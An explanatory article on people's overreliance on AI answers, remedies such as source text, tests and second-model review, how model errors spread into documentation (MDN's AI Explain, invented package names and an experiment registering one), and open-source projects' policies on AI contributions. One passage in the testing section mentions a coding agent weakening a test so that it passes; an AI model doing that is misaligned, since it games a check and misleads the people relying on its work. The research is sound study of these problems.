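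| | Accepted the system's label | Labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every picture | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only when the system was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses cut reliance sharply but hardly changed accuracy. The paper reports the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, but it is 0.09 standard deviations, far too small to distinguish from chance with 60 people in each group. Some participants admitted choosing to do the work themselves just to collect the bonus, then entering the label the system had already given them. With a bonus on every picture, people also accepted far fewer labels in cases where the system was better than they were (29.7%, down from 73.4%).

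Paying people for correct answers reduces blind trust more than paying them for effort. Shaw and Nave's participants became more selective about which AI answers they accepted when they earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether they were right.

### Teaching people how models fail

There is little good evidence on training. The students in San Diego saw an instructor demonstrate Copilot's mistakes in a lecture, and about half trusted it more afterward. Nobody measured whether they became better at catching errors.

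Practice with feedback looks more promising. The medical labellers in Epping and colleagues' field experiment missed fewer cancerous cells when half of their practice images showed one. A software team could similarly plant known errors in practice reviews and tell reviewers which ones they missed. It's unclear whether this would work for code, where faults vary more than cells do. The team would also have to keep the practice code separate from anything people use.

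Training could also backfire if it teaches people a list of old mistakes. A programmer who has learned that models invent package names may feel safe once a package turns out to exist, and then accept a false description of what it does.

### Running the code

Running code tests a model's answer in a way that judging its tone can't, because the result depends on the software and not on how well the answer is written. Python, for example, gives an error when an option doesn't exist, however confidently the model recommended it. Programmers have several checks of this kind.

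- **Running the program** reveals crashes, including those caused by missing packages and options, as long as the faulty line actually runs.
- **A type checker** reads the code without running it and compares each call with the inputs that the function declares. It can catch an invented option early, but only if the library declares its options in enough detail.
- **A test** runs the code on an example with a known right result, so it can catch code that works but gives the wrong answer.
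- **A link to the official documentation** lets the reader confirm that a function or option exists and see what it does.

Much of the benefit comes from how little time a check takes. In the earlier example, a five-minute check was worth doing only if the model was wrong more than 10% of the time. A ten-second check that caught the same share of errors would be worth doing at any error rate above about 0.3%. Quick checks can therefore stay worthwhile long after models have become too accurate to justify slow ones.

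But these checks can miss errors too. Suppose the programmer deletes the invented `punctuation_pattern`, and the line now runs and ignores punctuation as intended. According to the scikit-learn reference page, the default setting counts only words of two or more characters. If the documents are about programming, the languages C and R will be left out of the counts without an error message. A test with "R" in the sample text would catch this, but only if someone thinks to check one-letter words.

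Having the same model write both the code and the tests is also risky. If the programmer wanted every word counted, the option that skips common English words is a mistake as well. A model that has misunderstood the request may write a test that checks that "the" is missing, and the test will pass, which shows only that the code and the test agree. The programmer can avoid this by writing down a few expected results before looking at the code, which takes much less time than solving the task.

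Tests written by people can also be too weak. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. Ordinary tests usually miss security holes, as they did for one participant in Perry and colleagues' study. Readers still have to check the accompanying explanation against the documentation.

People also have to run the tests, and very few of the researchers in O'Brien and colleagues' study mentioned automated tests. A project can run its tests automatically on every proposed change, so that running them isn't left to each person. A coding agent can run them too, but someone should check that it hasn't weakened a test to make it pass.

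### Asking a second model

A second model can read the whole answer, including the explanations that tests don't cover. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Models then reviewed the work in fresh sessions, without the conversation that had produced it.

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
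|---|---|
| One by the same model | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by the same model | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by each model | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The two models found partly different errors, so combining them helped, but 65 errors were missed by both. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as one review by each model (76 against 82 of the 145 errors where both results were available), and the difference could be due to chance. So the advantage may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

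The figures are rough. A program matched the models' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It compared the comments with Korean text, but many of the same-model reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors those reviews found. The original output of the same-model reviews has not survived. In other runs, the mixed pair found as few as 44.7% of the errors.

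On average, fewer than a third of the comments in a review matched a planted error, though some of the others may have pointed to real faults that were already there. Using a keyword search, Song counted 136 objections in which a reviewing model wrongly treated a tool or feature as nonexistent, possibly because the model's training data didn't cover it. A programmer who asks a second model to check for invented options may therefore find it just as wrong about what exists as the first.

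In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) found higher detection rates with a different kind of document, psychology papers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten papers and had AI models and two commercial review tools look for them. GPT-5.5 found 71, the most of any single system, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times didn't turn up more errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

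Omissions were also hard to catch in technical work. Song found that reviews by the same model and by GPT-5.4 caught about half of the factual errors but only about a fifth of the missing functions. This gap is serious because human readers also tend to miss omissions, as they did in the experiment on moral scenarios.

False alarms could create a lot of work, though Litvak didn't measure them. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to find its 71 errors. The 11 systems in the main comparison made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. Many may have been correct, since the papers had faults of their own, but someone would have to read every comment to check. The models in both studies date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones probably catch more errors.

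A reader who accepts an answer because a second model approved it is blindly trusting the checker instead of the first model. The reader may still be better off. If the first model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and the checker finds 57% of the errors, as the mixed pair did in Song's best run, about 22 errors remain, and the reader has done no work. But approval can make people too confident. Irons and colleagues found that people who thought another AI had checked the answers rated their trust in the first AI at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who read the article.

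The checker's objections become less useful as the first model makes fewer errors. If the same checker also objects to 10% of right answers, it will raise about 123 objections, of which 28 are real. If the first model improves and gets only 10 answers wrong, the checker will raise about 105 objections, of which 6 are real. A reader who investigates the objections will find that most are wrong and soon learn to ignore them.

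A second model is more useful if it supplies evidence that the reader can check without trusting the model. A line from the official documentation can settle whether an option exists. A failing test can show a fault in the code, if the test checks for the right result.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

Showing people source text has the best experimental evidence for reducing blind trust. In randomised experiments, links to sources and passages from them both helped people reject wrong answers. Having the model state its doubts has the next-best evidence, especially when the doubts point to something specific that people can check. However, the strongest result for stated doubts came from an experiment that made checking unusually rewarding.

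Running code and tests belongs near the top for a different reason. It certainly exposes the errors it covers, although none of these experiments measured how much it improves people's decisions. The evidence for using a second model to check answers is weaker, because the studies counted the errors that models found but didn't measure whether people then made better decisions. Reminders, withheld answers and bonuses for independent work reduce reliance without reliably helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. There is too little evidence to rank training. Explanations written by the answering model have been tested well enough to show that they shouldn't count as a safeguard.

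As errors become rarer, automatic tests should hold up best, because they don't depend on anyone staying alert. Source text will help only if people still look at it. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants ignored the links even though half of the answers were wrong, so showing the relevant passage beside the answer would be safer than linking to it. People will probably stop noticing fixed reminders. Warnings about specific values could keep working if they become rarer along with the errors, but this requires a model that can detect its few remaining mistakes.

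## What happens when a wrong answer enters reference material?

When a wrong answer moves from a private chat into documentation or shared code, more people rely on it and fewer of them check it. One error can then waste the time of thousands of readers, so people should check an answer much more carefully before publishing it than before using it privately. But reference pages contained plenty of outdated and insecure advice before language models existed, and models can help people find and fix it.

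Unlike people using a chat, readers of a published page often don't know when a model wrote it. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, interviewed 27 software professionals, who generally distrusted assistants' suggestions and checked them in much the same way as other people's code. That caution doesn't help readers who don't know that a model wrote the page. The page may also omit any doubt the model expressed, since an editor tidying up the text is likely to delete "I'm not sure".

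Publishing model-written text can also undermine one of the better remedies for blind trust, which is checking a model's answer against the official documentation. The documentation may contain the same mistake if a model wrote it too. A programmer who doubts the answer and looks it up then finds two sources that agree, and has no reason to look further.

People also copy from reference pages, and correcting the original answer doesn't correct the copies. Klemmer and colleagues cite earlier studies that found insecure code from Stack Overflow in finished software, including many Android apps.

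### One check for many readers

In the earlier example, a five-minute check that caught half of the errors was worth doing only if the model was wrong more than 10% of the time. That was for one reader, who would lose 100 minutes by accepting an error. If $N$ readers would each lose $L$ minutes, a check that costs $c$ minutes and catches a share $s$ of errors pays when the error rate $p$ satisfies

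$$p > \frac{c}{N \times s \times L}$$

For 1,000 readers, the threshold is

$$\frac{5}{1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 100} = 0.01\%$$

If the model is wrong 5% of the time, this five-minute check saves readers an average of 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours. If the readers each did the check themselves, it would take them 5,000 minutes in total, and half of them would still miss any given error.

Showing that a model is reliable enough to skip the check would be very hard. To be 95% sure that its error rate is below 0.01%, a publisher would need about 30,000 right answers in a row on the same kind of question. If the model is wrong 5% of the time and each check catches half of the remaining errors, nine checks are worth doing. In practice, the later checks would probably have to be different tests, because repeating the same one finds nothing new.

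The calculation assumes that all 1,000 readers act on the error and that each loses 100 minutes. If someone corrects the page after 20 people have lost time, only those 20 count, and the threshold rises to 0.5%. Readers will probably report a command that fails immediately, but a security hole in working code could affect all of them before anyone notices. Copies of the page could expose more people to the error.

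The calculation also includes everyone's losses, but the person who publishes the page doesn't bear most of them. A programmer who writes notes for personal use and then shares them still has a threshold of 10% if they consider only their own time.

### Mozilla's AI Explain

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs MDN, a documentation site for web developers that has about 17 million readers a month. On June 28, 2023, Mozilla added an "AI Explain" button to MDN's code examples. Readers who pressed it got an explanation written by GPT-3.5. Mozilla withdrew the feature after 65 hours.

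MDN's *Reflections on AI Explain* describes how the team tested the feature before releasing it. They had GPT-3.5 explain all 25,820 code examples on the site and asked GPT-4 to grade the explanations. Staff then read a random sample of those that GPT-4 had not rated highly. From that sample they could judge whether GPT-4's criticisms were fair, but not how many errors it had missed. Staff also checked explanations of common concepts and of some difficult examples. They wanted to help beginners rather than match the precision of MDN's own documentation, and they decided the explanations were useful often enough to release.

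While the feature was live, 24,132 visitors generated 44,229 explanations. They voted on only 3.34% of these, and 68.9% of the votes were "helpful", close to MDN's usual 70% to 75% approval, so the votes gave little sign of trouble. People who need code explained are often poorly placed to notice that the explanation is wrong.

On June 30, a community member filed a public complaint that the explanations were incorrect and misleading, and 1,287 people upvoted it. On social media, people posted 11 examples of inaccurate or misleading output. Four involved web features too new to be in GPT-3.5's training data, and two explanations left out important syntax details. Mozilla's *Responsibly empowering developers with AI on MDN* gives an ordinary-looking example, in which the code defined a grid with two rows but the explanation described two rows and two columns.

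A late change of model also caused problems. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 just before the launch, and Mozilla had done most of its testing on the older version. MDN attributes four of the 11 examples to this change. A publisher can't assume that a new version of a model will make the same mistakes as the version it tested.

We can't calculate an error rate from eleven bad examples, and most of the 44,229 explanations may have been fine. The errors were also unusually easy to contain. Readers could see from the button that an AI system had written the explanation, and the explanations were separate from the documentation, so Mozilla could remove them all about 12 hours after the complaint. It kept another feature, AI Help, which answered questions using MDN's articles and showed which ones it had used. A later version could also draw on other knowledge, but MDN promised on its *AI Help* page to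 indicate when it did.

### An invented package in published instructions

In another case, a wrong package name appeared in a large company's own installation instructions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a tool that people run by typing `huggingface-cli`. It comes in a package named `huggingface_hub`, but AI models repeatedly recommended installing `huggingface-cli`, a package that did not exist.

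Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package under a name that language models had made up, to see whether anyone would install it (*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, 2024). Because automated scanners also download new packages, Lanyado uploaded a second one with a nonsense name for comparison. In three months, the first package had more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered genuine.

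Lanyado then searched public code and found that several large companies used or recommended the package. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Lanyado created the package in December 2023, and by February 2024 it was in the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a research project from Alibaba.

Before Lanyado uploaded the package, anyone who tried the install command would have seen an error. Afterwards the command succeeded, so running it no longer exposed the mistake. The only sign of a problem was that the tool was missing, and people who had already installed the real tool might not have noticed anything wrong.

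The case doesn't prove that a model wrote Alibaba's instructions. A person could easily have guessed the wrong name, since it is the command that runs the tool. The download count may include many repeat or automated installations. Whatever its origin, the mistake became more believable once it came from the developers of the software readers were installing.

### How often models invent package names

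Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models name software packages that do not exist. They collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and compared the package names with the official lists for Python and JavaScript. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% did not match a real package.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models and checked the names against the live lists.

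| | Share of package names that did not exist |
|---|---|
| **Spracklen and colleagues** | |
| Downloadable models, average | 21.7% |
| Commercial models, average | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the lowest | 3.6% |
| **Churilov** | |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% |

The best of the newer models did no better than GPT-4 Turbo. DeepSeek V3.2, which anyone can download, did about as well as the commercial ones. The newer models date from October 2025 to March 2026, so they are behind the current leaders. They also answered without looking anything up.

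Small models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some very small, had an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python. When the models could use retrieved information, the rate fell to 11.5%.

Rates also depend on what researchers count. An answer can name several packages, and Churilov found that only 2.2% to 3.4% of all answers contained an invented one. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counted answers, and found an invented package in 1.8% of GPT-4o's JavaScript answers, 3.5% of its Python answers and 11.0% of its answers about Rust, a less widely used language.

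Models often repeat a mistake. Spracklen and colleagues took questions that had produced an invented package name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. In their study, 81% of the invented names came from only one model, but Churilov tested five newer models and found 104 names that all of them invented. More than half of those differed by one character from the name of a real package.

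Two people using different models can therefore publish the same wrong name independently. A reader who compares their pages may mistake the agreement for confirmation.

### How much reference material do models write?

In August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that a model had written or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The share was close to zero before 2022 and has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran detection software on them. They corrected for the software's errors, partly by checking how often it wrongly flagged pages from before ChatGPT.

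Model-written text is less common on sites that people tend to treat as authoritative. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appeared on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .gov or .edu pages. The figure was 11.6% for the sites with the best links from the rest of the web, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% for the least connected, which include small businesses and personal sites.

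These figures don't separate out technical documentation or measure accuracy. They also include pages that a person wrote and a model only revised.

Nobody seems to have directly compared the error rates of model-written and human-written software documentation. The closest evidence comes from Wikipedia. Wiki Education, which trains students and others to edit the encyclopedia, tested 3,078 new articles from its programs with a detector called Pangram. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Pangram flagged 178 of them as AI-written and that about half of the staff spent a month reviewing those 178.

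Wiki Education expected to find made-up sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two thirds had a problem that was harder to spot. They cited real sources on the right subject, but the sources didn't contain the information attributed to them. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every sentence with a citation. Someone who checked only that the sources existed would have missed the problem, and Wiki Education says that most of the edits it removed had looked acceptable at first.

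A statement can be true even if its source doesn't support it, so the number of failures isn't the number of false statements. Wiki Education also didn't report the same check on articles that Pangram hadn't flagged, so the result can't show how much better human editors do. The articles date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may cite sources more accurately. But Wiki Education's July update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), still describes citations that don't support the text as a frequent problem.

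*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) cites studies that found model-written content relied more on non-academic or less reliable sources than human-written content did. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia with entries written by a language model, in October 2025.

Model-written text is also spreading within Wikipedia. A few people in Wiki Education's programs began their drafts by copying part of an existing article, and the AI detector Pangram flagged the drafts because a model had written the copied part. Translating an article with AI can also introduce errors, as 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports.

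### Human reference material goes out of date too

People also publish wrong answers and leave them uncorrected. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) looked for comments that called an answer "deprecated", "outdated" or similar. In 58.4% of cases, the comment appeared within 24 hours of the answer, which suggests that the answer was already obsolete when posted. People eventually updated only 20.5% of the obsolete answers.

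The study covered only the 52,177 answers that had attracted such a comment, about 0.2% of the site's 23 million, so it doesn't show what share of all answers was obsolete. The 58.4% is also approximate, because a quarter of the answers in a sample the researchers checked by hand turned out not to be obsolete.

Even when nobody updated an answer, the comment underneath could still warn careful readers. A documentation page often has no place for corrections. If a model rewrites the answer for another page, it may leave out the warning, along with the date that might have shown readers the advice was old.

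Wikipedia has similar maintenance problems. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), more than half of Wikipedia's articles never improve in quality. Wikipedia also has a history of mass-producing articles by machine. Automated programs created more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and one person used such a program to generate over a million articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition.

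Language models add more pages to reference material, and those pages are all similarly polished. On a human-written site, clumsy writing or a broken example may show that a page has been neglected. Readers have fewer clues about which model-written pages to doubt.

### Errors that return to the models

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, so a published mistake can influence later models. Common Crawl, the archive that Visokay and colleagues sampled, is also a major source of training data. Churilov suggests that shared training data may be one reason different companies' models invent the same package names. If tutorials refer to a package by an informal name, all the models may learn that name.

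If a model wrongly guesses the name of an obscure option and people publish the guess in tutorials and shared code, the next model's training data will contain many copies of it, and that model may repeat it as an established fact.

It is unclear how often this happens, because nobody appears to have traced an invented name from one model's answer through a published page and into a later model. The best models invented packages at about the same rate in 2024 and 2026, while AI text on the web grew rapidly, so there is no obvious sign of a worsening cycle. But this is weak evidence, because improvements in the models could have hidden the effect. Churilov also reused questions that had been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the newer models' training data.

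Future models may also have fewer human corrections to learn from. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites research showing that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Other readers and future models can learn from a correction on a public site, but usually nobody else finds out when a programmer discovers the same mistake in a private chat.

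### Using models to repair old pages

The number of faulty pages depends on how quickly people repair them as well as on how many they publish. If a site gains the same number of faulty pages each month and its editors repair a fixed share of the existing ones, the total eventually settles at

$$\text{faulty pages} = \frac{\text{new faulty pages per month}}{\text{share repaired per month}}$$

The table uses invented figures. New faulty pages could also include old pages that a software update has made wrong.

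| | New pages per month | Wrong | Repaired per month | Faulty pages in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the pages | 10 | 10% | 2% | 50 |
| A model writes them | 100 | 2% | 2% | 100 |
| A model writes them and helps with repairs | 100 | 2% | 10% | 20 |

In the second row, a new page is much less likely to be wrong, but there are eventually twice as many faulty pages for people to find and copy. In the third row, faster repairs more than make up for the extra volume.

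There is some evidence that models can help repair reference material. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* cites research in which language models found, checked and repaired citations. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mix of real package names and names the models had invented, and asked whether each package existed. Three of the four were right more than 75% of the time, so they could recognise many of their own inventions when asked directly. An official list is a better check for package names, but a model could help find the pages that need checking.

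Wiki Education tells its students not to draft articles with chatbots, but encourages them to use AI to find sources and gaps. It surveyed seven classes about these uses and received 102 responses. Of the responses that reported using AI, 87% called it helpful. Students said it pointed out sections and more recent information that an article lacked. These are the students' opinions, and nobody measured whether the articles became more accurate.

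Editors have also tried using models for very small contributions. In *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (2026), 375 editors saw machine-written descriptions for 3,968 articles, and other editors reverted only 20 of the resulting edits. The researchers still recommended that in several languages, including English, only people with at least 50 previous edits use the feature. The low number of reverts is encouraging, but it could also mean that few people checked the edits.

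If a model does all the maintenance, updates can also stop without readers noticing, because an article looks the same whether or not anything is still maintaining it. DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported on August 5 that Grokipedia, whose model decides when to edit its entries, appeared not to have updated any articles since April 24.

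## On what terms should model-written documentation and code be accepted?

A project can reasonably accept model-written material if a named person takes responsibility for it and each kind of statement in it has passed a check that could have exposed an error. Much of this checking can be automated for code, but checking documentation depends far more on people, so a site without enough people to do it has good reason to refuse model-written text. Rules differ widely as of late 2026, and several changed during the year, not all in the same direction.

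### Bans

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned answers written with it. According to *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022), people were flooding the site with these answers, which the moderators said "have a high rate of being incorrect".

The ban was still in place when DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* described the reasons on the site's help page: readers expect answers from people, AI-generated answers can't reliably cite sources, and anyone who wants a chatbot's answer can easily get one elsewhere. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, was meanwhile trying a compromise on three of its smaller sites, where a model drafted answers that stayed hidden until users with enough standing had checked and edited them.

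English Wikipedia's rules have become stricter. Its guideline of November 24, 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), only told editors not to generate new articles from scratch. On March 20, 2026, editors replaced it with one that also covers additions to existing articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it. Editors may still use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and to translate articles from another language edition, two exceptions that Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces. The German-language Wikipedia had adopted a similar ban in February, with almost two thirds of participants in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

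Some operating-system projects banned model-written code earlier, and copyright was a main reason. Gentoo, a version of Linux, did so in April 2024. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, began presuming that such code was of doubtful origin and requiring written approval for it.

The project behind QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, banned model-written contributions in 2025. Contributors must certify that they have the legal right to submit their work, and QEMU's *Code provenance* argues that nobody can yet be sure of this for a model's output. Berrangé, in *[PATCH v3 3/3] docs*, proposed the ban and wrote that it was "best to start strict and safe, then relax". Contributors may still use AI for research or debugging.

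QEMU's developers are now arguing about whether to relax the project's ban on model-written contributions. In May, Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel* proposed allowing model-written tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. QEMU's published policy still contained the full ban in August.

### Disclosure, with a person who answers for the work

LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any tool they like, but its *AI Tool Use Policy* requires them to read and review everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to look at it. They should be able to answer questions about it, and they must label contributions that contain substantial amounts of generated material. The policy bars agents from acting in the project's spaces without human approval. It explicitly allows model-written documentation that a contributor has checked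 for correctness and edited.

LLVM adopted these rules after a rise during 2025 in what LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* calls "nuisance contributions". It took some of the wording from a draft by Fedora, a version of Linux, whose council approved a policy that October. Fedora also holds the contributor responsible and asks for disclosure.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has changed its rules most often. Its maintainers, who decide what goes into each part of it, agreed in late 2025 that a human must be accountable for every change and that contributors should disclose their tools. The written policy came with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Sasha Levin, who drafted the policy, had not committed to enforcing it.

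At first, Linux kernel contributors had to add an "Assisted-by" tag that named the model. Some developers objected that this gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information, so the tag became "Assisted-by: LLM". The September version of the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* still required the tag, but by November the document had no section on it.

### The same terms as everyone else

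The Linux kernel project is now close to accepting model-written code on the same terms as any other code. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes bans on AI coding tools, and Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) quotes him calling a ban "utterly stupid".

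That headline is slightly overstated. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a fuller account of the maintainers' meeting from the news site LWN. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch (a proposed change), but they want that information in the cover letter, which introduces a set of patches to reviewers, and not in the changelog, which stays with the code. So reviewers may still learn that a model wrote something, but a programmer who finds a fault five years later probably won't.

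The kernel also doesn't let an AI agent sign off a patch, because only a person can certify the right to submit it. It has a separate procedure for bugs that an AI assistant finds, which is stricter than anything LLVM requires.

A QEMU developer in the thread *[RFC PATCH 3/4] docs/code-provenance* complained that 80% of LLVM's draft policy had nothing to do with AI and only restated what the project expects of any contribution. That description seems fair, but LLVM had managed without a formal policy on nuisance contributions until models made them easy to produce.

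### Seconds to write, hours to check

The argument for most of these rules is that they protect volunteers' time. A model can produce a plausible patch or article in seconds, and someone else then has to work out whether it is right. Bonzini argues that AI reduces the effort of writing patches but not of reviewing them, and may even make review harder, because the reviewer can't assume that the submitter has thought about every line.

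LLVM's "golden rule" is that the project should gain more from a contribution than its reviewers spend on it. Suppose a share $q$ of submissions are good, a good one is worth $V$ minutes to the project, and each takes $r$ minutes to review. If reviewers miss a share $m$ of the bad ones, and each of those costs $H$ minutes later, reviewing is worthwhile when

$$qV > r + (1-q)\,m\,H$$

Suppose $V = 120$ and $r = 30$. If reviewers catch every bad submission, only a quarter of submissions need to be good. If they miss a fifth of the bad ones and each miss wastes 600 minutes, more than 62.5% need to be good.

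Better models raise $q$, the share of submissions that are good, but they can also increase the number of submissions. A maintainer with 20 hours a week can do 40 half-hour reviews. If 50 submissions arrive and 10% are good, the maintainer finds about 4 good ones. If 200 arrive and 70% are good, the maintainer finds about 28, but is just as busy and leaves about 112 good submissions waiting.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay people who reported security flaws. By 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was complaining that people were using chatbots to generate long, polite, detailed reports of flaws that didn't exist. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit them.

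The reports had already begun to improve by September 2025, when a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent curl a list of suspected faults found with AI tools, many of which were real. By spring 2026 Stenberg said that the junk had largely stopped and that more and more good reports were arriving, mostly made with AI. This was better for curl's users, but the developers still had to read every report and fix the faults.

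The kernel's procedure for AI-found bugs shifts some of that work back to the person using the AI. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant must try to demonstrate the fault, then write a fix, test it, and state anything it couldn't build or test. The document's reason for requiring a fix is that an assistant able to find a bug can nearly always fix it too, which few people would have claimed in 2023.

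Models can also help with reviewing, which weakens Bonzini's claim. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the kernel project has started using them this way. LLVM allows such tools if a reviewer has chosen to use them and a person stays in control, but forbids tools that post unchecked comments, because they give maintainers more to read.

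### Can anyone enforce a ban?

Enforcing a ban requires some way to tell which submissions a model wrote. Detection software makes mistakes, and even a small error rate matters when most contributors are honest. Suppose a detector catches 90% of model-written submissions and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If a model wrote 10% of 1,000 submissions, the detector flags 90 of those and 18 written by people, so one accusation in six is false. If a model wrote only 2%, it flags 18 of those and about 20 written by people, so more than half of the accusations are false. Contributors who edit a model's text before submitting it will be harder to catch.

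Wikipedia's guideline warns that style alone doesn't prove a language model wrote a text, because some people naturally write like one. Stack Exchange ran into the same problem. In 2023, it told moderators across its sites that they could no longer act on a post just because it seemed AI-generated or a tool had flagged it, according to *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*. By February 2024, it was offering every site a banner to remind people that AI-generated answers weren't allowed.

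Stack Exchange (2024) had tested that banner on Stack Overflow. Users flagged fewer posts as AI-generated, and the banner had no significant effect on how many answers people wrote. Some contributors presumably obeyed the rule once they knew about it. But the flags only reflect users' suspicions, so their number would also have fallen if people had become better at disguising AI-generated answers.

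A ban can be useful even if many violations go unnoticed. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, editors who are reasonably sure a model wrote something don't have to list its errors before acting on it. Anyone who wants to keep the text has to show that it meets Wikipedia's standards. This reverses the imbalance by putting the work of checking on the person who saved time by using the model. Editors often can't be sure, according to the page, but some people admit to using a model when asked. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's editing software has also warned people who paste text containing a chatbot's hidden data, which will mostly catch careless users.

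But a ban gives people who use models anyway a reason to hide it. Reviewers then don't find out who used a model, which they might have learned under a disclosure rule.

LLVM's approach largely avoids the problem of detection, because maintainers judge the contribution itself, which is part of their job, and don't have to prove how somebody wrote it. If a contribution looks like more trouble than it is worth, a maintainer can paste in a standard reply that asks the contributor to justify it. If the contributor doesn't improve it, moderators can lock the conversation.

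### Does a label change how people review?

Supporters of labels expect reviewers to read labelled work more carefully. Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, wanted to shorten the kernel's tag but keep it as a "careful review" signal. When another developer proposed dropping the requirement, Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior kernel maintainer, replied that the tag was already useful for many patches. Testimony from such experienced reviewers deserves some weight, but nobody in the debate had measured whether labels lead to more careful review.

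Other maintainers evidently disagreed. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, noted that at least one was removing the tags before accepting patches. The developer who wanted to drop the tags called the data they provided "flawed at best".

There is some reason to doubt that labeling model-written work helps readers catch errors, since Kabir and colleagues' participants usually knew which answers came from ChatGPT and still missed many errors. A label can't keep people alert if they see it on most of what they read, and they learn little from it once nearly everyone uses a model.

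A label is more useful if it describes what the model did. In reply to Corbet, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a form such as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". Bonzini's proposal for QEMU has a similar "AI-used-for:" line, which lists "code", "tests", "docs" or "research". A reviewer who sees that a model wrote both the code and its tests knows that both may reflect the same misunderstanding, and can write one test independently.

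Labels can also carry a stigma. In an argument about a policy for the Haskell programming language's compiler, Moritz (2026) asked whether some people objected to model-assisted work even when a contributor met every condition. If so, Moritz argued, the disclosure requirement would not only record where work came from but also single out work that the project didn't really accept. Contributors who expect that treatment will be less willing to disclose.

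None of these labels is meant for readers. LLVM states that its labels exist to help reviewers, not to track which parts of the project a model generated. People who read the finished documentation still depend entirely on the reviewer.

### Do rules written for early models still fit?

Some of the original reasons for banning AI answers have weakened. Stack Overflow's moderators were reacting to the first version of ChatGPT, and current models make far fewer mistakes. Many can also search the web and cite what they find, although the sources don't always support the text. But the argument that readers can easily get an AI answer elsewhere has grown stronger since 2022, because more people have access to a capable model.

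Bonzini argues that QEMU should revise its blanket ban on AI-assisted contributions. The ban was easy to maintain while models' output was rarely usable on its own, but became harder to justify as the tools improved. Other projects that accept AI-assisted work had also avoided serious legal trouble so far.

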